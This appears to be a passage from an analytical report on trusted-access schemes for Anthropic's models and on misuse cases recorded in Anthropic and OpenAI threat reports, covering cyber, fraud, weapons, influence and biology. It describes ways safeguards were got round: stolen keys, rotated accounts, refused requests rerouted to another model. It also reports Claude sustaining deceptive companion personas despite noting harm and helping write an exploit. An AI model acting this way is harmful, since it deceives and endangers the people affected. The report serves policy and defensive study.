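Without special access, the safeguards blocked all 50 tasks at the first prompt. With Red Team Access, the model completed 34, the same number as with no safeguards, so on tasks like these Anthropic depends almost entirely on having approved the right people. Approving the wrong person for Defense Access matters much less, because the safeguards still blocked most of the tasks at that level.

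Individuals must show a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations provide registration details, and those seeking Red Team Access need evidence of real security work, such as an accreditation or recent credit for finding a flaw. A small testing firm without such credentials must have existed for at least a year, employ two certified testers and document recent work.

These rules leave out some people with good reasons to apply. A self-employed tester can't get Red Team Access, however skilled, and neither can a new firm with no accreditation or track record. Security companies can't yet offer a product that lets their own customers prompt the model. A decision within two days is quick, but a firm that applies during a break-in may need help within hours.

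The life sciences scheme opened later and more cautiously. It offers Mythos 5.1 with safeguards suited to professional research, and keeps the safeguards for other subjects in place. As of September, Anthropic had enrolled only the first participants, in partnership with the US government. Some large life sciences companies already had the classifier exemptions described earlier.

OpenAI restricts its GPT-Rosalind biology models to approved organisations, and also offers some scientists a less restricted version of its ordinary services. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* acknowledges that standard safeguards can create "high friction" for legitimate researchers. The programme admits only selected institutions that have service agreements with OpenAI, which considers their governance, biosafety and security. An independent scientist or a small university without such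 an agreement may be just as trustworthy, but cannot get access through this programme.

Checking an institution also reveals little about each person who works there. An approved employee might misuse the model, or someone might steal their login. If each of an institution's 75 users had a 0.1% chance (an invented figure) of losing control of their account in a given year, the chance of at least one loss that year would be about 7% (1 − 0.999⁷⁵). Across 1,000 such institutions, Anthropic could expect 75 stolen accounts a year.

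Anthropic tries to limit the damage by requiring participants to use multi-factor authentication and, for Defense Access, to replace API keys at least every seven days. From 15 December 2026, Defense Access will no longer allow long-lived keys. Organisations seeking Red Team Access must also attest that they carry out background checks and use devices they control. A thief who stole a seven-day key at a random moment could use it for three and a half days on average. That would be of little use for a biological project that needed months of help, but it could be plenty of time to write an exploit.

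Anthropic normally keeps participants' data so that it can look for misuse, including by account thieves, but it exempts some organisations' internal use.

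## What recorded misuse shows

Once people are using a model, its developer can compare the misuse cases it wrote beforehand with what offenders do. The main public evidence is in threat intelligence reports. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. They fall into seven areas: cyberattacks, influence operations, surveillance, fraud, biology, conventional weapons and the copying of models. Anthropic chose the most notable and novel cases, so they are not a sample of ordinary misuse.

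### How a developer finds misuse

An investigation usually begins when a classifier blocks a request, an automated system flags a suspicious pattern, or an outsider sends a tip. Anthropic found seven of the nine influence campaigns through its own detection and investigations. It learned of one in the Central African Republic from All Eyes on Wagner, a project that tracks the Russian mercenary group. OpenAI told it about another, in Kenya, after noticing repeat offenders on its own service.

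Investigators then look for linked accounts and read many conversations together. OpenAI (2025) described this as looking for patterns of behaviour rather than judging isolated exchanges.

Investigators compare internet addresses, payment details and public records with what users reveal about themselves to work out who is responsible. Three groups of Iranian propagandists hid their location from Anthropic, but named their institutions and job titles in conversation with the model. Attribution is often uncertain, so Anthropic states its confidence. It had high confidence that one influence campaign was linked to officials of the United Arab Emirates, but low confidence that a person recruiting informants among Uyghurs in Syria was a contractor for Chinese state security.

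Finally, the developer bans the accounts, trains its detectors on what it learned, and may share the details with the authorities, other companies and victims. A ban may not keep the user out. One person in Bangladesh, who produced fake news supporting a political party, rotated through 29 accounts.

Anthropic reported that it banned 832 accounts for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. About two-thirds of them had used AI to write malware, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026).

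### Cyberattacks, fraud and weapons

In the spring of 2026, a French-speaking activist used Claude to attack European political parties, media outlets and think tanks. The activist worked alone for a month, using API keys stolen from Anthropic's customers. Claude coordinated a group of AI agents that looked for weaknesses, and helped write an exploit for a previously undocumented flaw in website software. The activist targeted 42 organisations and broke into the systems of at least 14. The activist then used the stolen data to build a search engine of people linked to a political movement, and put it on the dark web.

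Anthropic thinks a campaign like this would have needed several skilled people a year earlier. The methods were mostly familiar. Across the cyber cases, attackers relied on stolen passwords, devices without the latest updates, and phishing. But one person could get more done than before. In some cases an attacker went from first access to large-scale theft in two or three hours.

The main fraud case shows a similar saving in labour. A Chinese app studio built more than 20 dating apps on which most of the profiles were Claude in disguise, though it advertised the service as fully human. Users paid to keep talking. Over two weeks in April 2026, more than 4,700 invented people exchanged about 2.36 million messages with at least 25,000 users. If a person could write one message a minute, the studio would have needed about 490 full-time staff to send that many:

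2,360,000 ÷ 60 ÷ 80 hours ≈ 490

The studio still paid gig workers to make live video calls and follow users on social media, because this reassured users who had become suspicious. In the invented invoice fraud, too, the model was most useful for keeping up a convincing conversation and did not help with some later steps. In a few of the exchanges Anthropic sampled, Claude noted the harm in its reasoning, for instance when a user disclosed a serious illness, but stayed in character. Its instructions looked like those for an ordinary companion app.

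Anthropic also found six cases involving conventional weapons. In the most advanced, a group in northern Yemen was working on a guided rocket and two missile programmes. Its members used Claude in place of software engineers to write and test guidance software. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of their requests but not all. The group test-fired a rocket, apparently without success, and returned to Claude within hours to find out why. Anthropic banned the accounts, but by then the group had built simulation software that it could run without Claude.

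A consultant probably working for the state intelligence service used Claude to design a system for monitoring about 25 million SIM cards in Mali. The finished system runs on the customer's own computers with a different AI model, so banning the consultant stopped further design work but did not shut the system down. When misuse produces a finished piece of software, it has to be detected early to prevent much harm.

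Copying accounts for by far the largest numbers of exchanges. Anthropic attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to Alibaba, and smaller campaigns to six other Chinese companies. Copying is misuse in a looser sense than the other cases, since these companies presumably wanted better products rather than to hurt anyone, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in stopping them. Copying also complicates the idea of marginal risk. When a developer cites a rival's open-weight model as something attackers already have, some of that model's abilities may have come from the developer's own model.

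### Influence campaigns and their audiences

Anthropic rated most of its influence cases on the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1 (material confined to one community on one platform) to 6. Of the eight it rated, one scored 1, three scored 2, three scored 3, and one scored 4.

A French advertising agency ran one of the campaigns that scored 2. It used Claude to write or rewrite at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages for some 70 fake news sites, taking whichever political side a client seemed to want. Few real people appear to have responded. The campaign that scored 4 was much less elaborate, but a radio station in the Central African Republic broadcast its pro-Russian material every day.

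OpenAI reported similar findings in October in *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*. The company had banned two groups of accounts, one Russian and one Iranian. The Iranian group invented seven journalists and placed nearly 100 articles under their names, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026). The group also used ChatGPT to write many social media comments, which appeared to attract little attention.

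The Russian group ran a supposed research centre in Latin America and tried to damage Ukraine's reputation there. OpenAI rated the campaign 5, its highest rating for any operation it had disrupted, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). Yet the group used ChatGPT mainly to write reports to a superior, and in most cases OpenAI did not see them use it for campaign material. They did use it to create fake leaked documents, according to Antoniuk's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026). But much of the centre's published work was original research by local employees, who apparently did not know whom they were working for.

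The campaign with the greatest reach depended heavily on people, while the mass-produced comments and articles mostly went unnoticed. Two years earlier, Ben Nimmo, an investigator at OpenAI, had told Michigan Public (2024) that AI lets propagandists produce more text and better translations but does not solve their main problem, which is getting it in front of people in a credible way. Tests of persuasion leave this problem out, because the simulated people in them have to read whatever the model writes. The Russian campaign's success may be overstated, because part of the evidence comes from reports by its own operators, who had good reason to impress their superior.

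### The five biology cases

Anthropic described five cases in which scientists used Claude for research that could support the development of biological weapons. It withheld the names of the scientists, their institutions and their countries, and did not claim that any of them meant harm.

| Research | What Claude contributed | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Making a mosquito-borne virus more harmful, at a military institute | None on the original grant application; later, editing of research papers | Anthropic banned the accounts in May 2026; the platform's operator was back within days |
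| How a bird virus adapts to mammals | Several weeks of planning and data analysis, by two weak models | Classifiers kept the work off stronger models |
| How a family of viruses evades the immune system | A complete grant application in about an hour | Classifiers did not block it |
| A catalogue of animal venoms, and software to design new molecules from them | Help building both | Anthropic banned the account in May for using Claude from a blocked region |
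| Redesigning toxins for a national research programme | Computational work and progress reports | Anthropic banned the accounts in May for the same reason |

All five projects could have had peaceful aims. The first was gain-of-function research, which gives an organism a new or stronger property and can help scientists prepare vaccines. The venom project's stated aim was to find painkillers and antidepressants. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, said the company did not know whether anyone had meant to turn the virus research into a weapon. The company acted anyway because a mistake could do so much damage.

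Two experts who reviewed Anthropic's findings before publication were alarmed. Volz, in *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, quoted Andrew Weber, a former US assistant secretary of defense, who saw "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using leading models. Susan Monarez, a former director of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, also thought the cases were real-world evidence of bad actors. According to an NBC News report quoted by Common Dreams, Anthropic suspected that every case involved links to the government or military of a banned country, deliberate concealment, or both.

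Other experts thought the work could be ordinary dual-use science. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, quoted Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University. He said the pathogens already threatened public health in parts of the world, so studying them was not suspicious in itself. Nor did a military institute's involvement prove there was a weapons programme, because the US military also funds research on infectious diseases. Koblentz would want to see the researchers' publications, their funding and other evidence of such a programme before drawing a conclusion. Another expert, who was not named, said the cases were compatible with legitimate scientists getting around a block to use the same tools as their American and European colleagues.

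The concealment is weaker evidence than it looks. Anyone who uses Claude from a blocked country has to hide their location, whether they are making a weapon or a vaccine. Suppose 5% of such projects belonged to a weapons programme (all invented figures). If every user hid their location, learning that one had done so would leave the chance at 5%. The request in the fifth case to keep the toxins' identities vague in progress reports is more informative, because the block does not explain it. If 60% of weapons researchers would make such a request and 20% of civilian ones, the chance would rise to

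(0.05 × 0.6) ÷ (0.05 × 0.6 + 0.95 × 0.2) ≈ 14%

A civilian might also want to keep a discovery from rivals, so even this clue leaves an innocent explanation more likely on these figures.

Koblentz's reading fits the published evidence better than that of Weber, who treated a suspicion as a finding. Anthropic still had grounds to ban the accounts, because they had broken its location rules regardless of the research's purpose. It searched 30 days of activity linked to what it called adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science. It concluded that the cases were not evidence of an imminent biological threat. If misuse requires an intent to cause harm, nobody has shown that any of the five was misuse.

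### Forecasts and the record

Developers expected many of these activities, but were less accurate about who would carry them out and how.

| | What developers had planned for | What Anthropic recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber attackers | Mainly people with little skill | A Russian espionage group, criminal gangs, computing students and a lone activist |
| Cyber methods | Help at the hardest steps, such as writing exploits | Help at almost every step, mostly with familiar methods |
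| Users of biological help | People with basic technical training and, at the higher threshold, well-funded expert teams | Working scientists, some with state support |
| Route to biological help | Most likely a public jailbreak | Resellers, hidden identities and weaker models |
| Conventional weapons and surveillance | Banned in Anthropic's usage rules, but no capability threshold | Six weapons cases and ten surveillance cases |

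Most of the people in the published cases had relevant training. The biologists were professionals, and the weapons developers already had expertise and hardware. Two members of a Chinese-speaking hacking group were undergraduates, but they were studying computing, and one had interned at a security company. The Russian propagandists included a former editor-in-chief.

These people do not resemble the novice on whom many assessments focus. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) describes a survey of more than 100 national security experts, who said that the chief danger of AI was that it would lower the barrier for less-skilled actors and states. The recorded cases do not prove the experts wrong, because Anthropic selected striking cases and there is little to report about a novice whose first question is refused. Novices may also be rare and still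 matter if one success would be catastrophic.

For cybersecurity, the larger set of 832 banned accounts is more useful. Anthropic concluded from it that technical skill no longer separates high-risk offenders from low-risk ones. The more dangerous offenders were good at orchestration, which means combining models and tools into a system that can carry out an attack. If that is right, a threat actor's profile should describe their ability to manage AI agents as well as their technical skill, and a test of exploit writing covers only part of the help that attackers get from AI.

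The recorded cases fit some of Anthropic's reasoning about biology fairly well. It had expected people to need sustained help, and the researcher studying the bird virus exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks. It had also argued that its weaker models could give little serious help, and it judged that this researcher got mostly clerical assistance. The grant application that took an hour does not contradict this reasoning, because a proposal is far from a finished experiment. Anthropic had thought a universal jailbreak the most likely route, but it mentioned none in the five cases. What it recorded was closer to two routes it had considered less likely, stolen keys and harmless-looking questions.

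In August, Anthropic warned that sophisticated actors would disguise dangerous work as ordinary research, and a month later it published cases that fit this description. This is weaker evidence of successful forecasting than it appears, because Anthropic had found several of the cases in May and may have based the warning on them.

The biology classifiers also worked as Anthropic intended, keeping novices from learning how to make known weapons. The venom and toxin projects involved trained people working on new molecules, so the classifiers let most of that work through. Anthropic now argues that a classifier cannot judge intent in such research, and that trusted access is the only safe way to offer the strongest biological abilities. The cases support the first claim, but the second is harder to establish because a government could vouch for the staff of a secret weapons programme as easily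 as for those of a hospital.

### What the record cannot show

Anthropic learned of two of the nine influence campaigns from outsiders, which suggests that its own systems miss some misuse. If a developer's searches find 40 operations, outsiders report 10, and 4 of those 10 were already among the 40, then the searches seem to catch about 40% of operations, and the total would be about 100 (40 × 10 ÷ 4). The true number would probably be higher, because operations that are hard for the developer to detect may also be hard for outsiders to detect. Anthropic has not published the overlap needed for this calculation. The platform in the first biology case also relied on a service that stored no conversations for Anthropic to search.

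The only recorded misuse involving Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models was one attempt at copying, but this is weak evidence that they are safe. Anthropic's safeguards on Fable may well have deterred offenders. One of the Chinese companies gave up trying to copy Fable's hacking abilities and turned to models with weaker protections. But Fable 5 was available to the public for only about nine weeks of the period because of its release date and the export controls.

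When offenders switch to another model, the first developer can usually no longer see what they do. After Anthropic's classifiers blocked the grant application in the first biology case, the platform's developer redirected refused requests to another company's model. Anthropic did not report what that model answered. Nobody reviews the logs of an open-weight model on a private computer, so misuse of such models could be common but almost absent from published reports.

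The record also cannot show what offenders would have done without AI. Anthropic describes uplift as the extra speed, scale and depth that a model gave an attacker, but it has no comparison group and relies on its investigators' judgement. Without Claude, the dating studio might have hired more gig workers, used a cheaper model or abandoned the idea, and the harm Claude added differs in each case. When a model refuses, investigators can sometimes see some of what offenders do instead. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a Chinese influence operation that apparently went ahead without the company's model. OpenAI also found signs that the people behind such operations were running Chinese models on their own computers.
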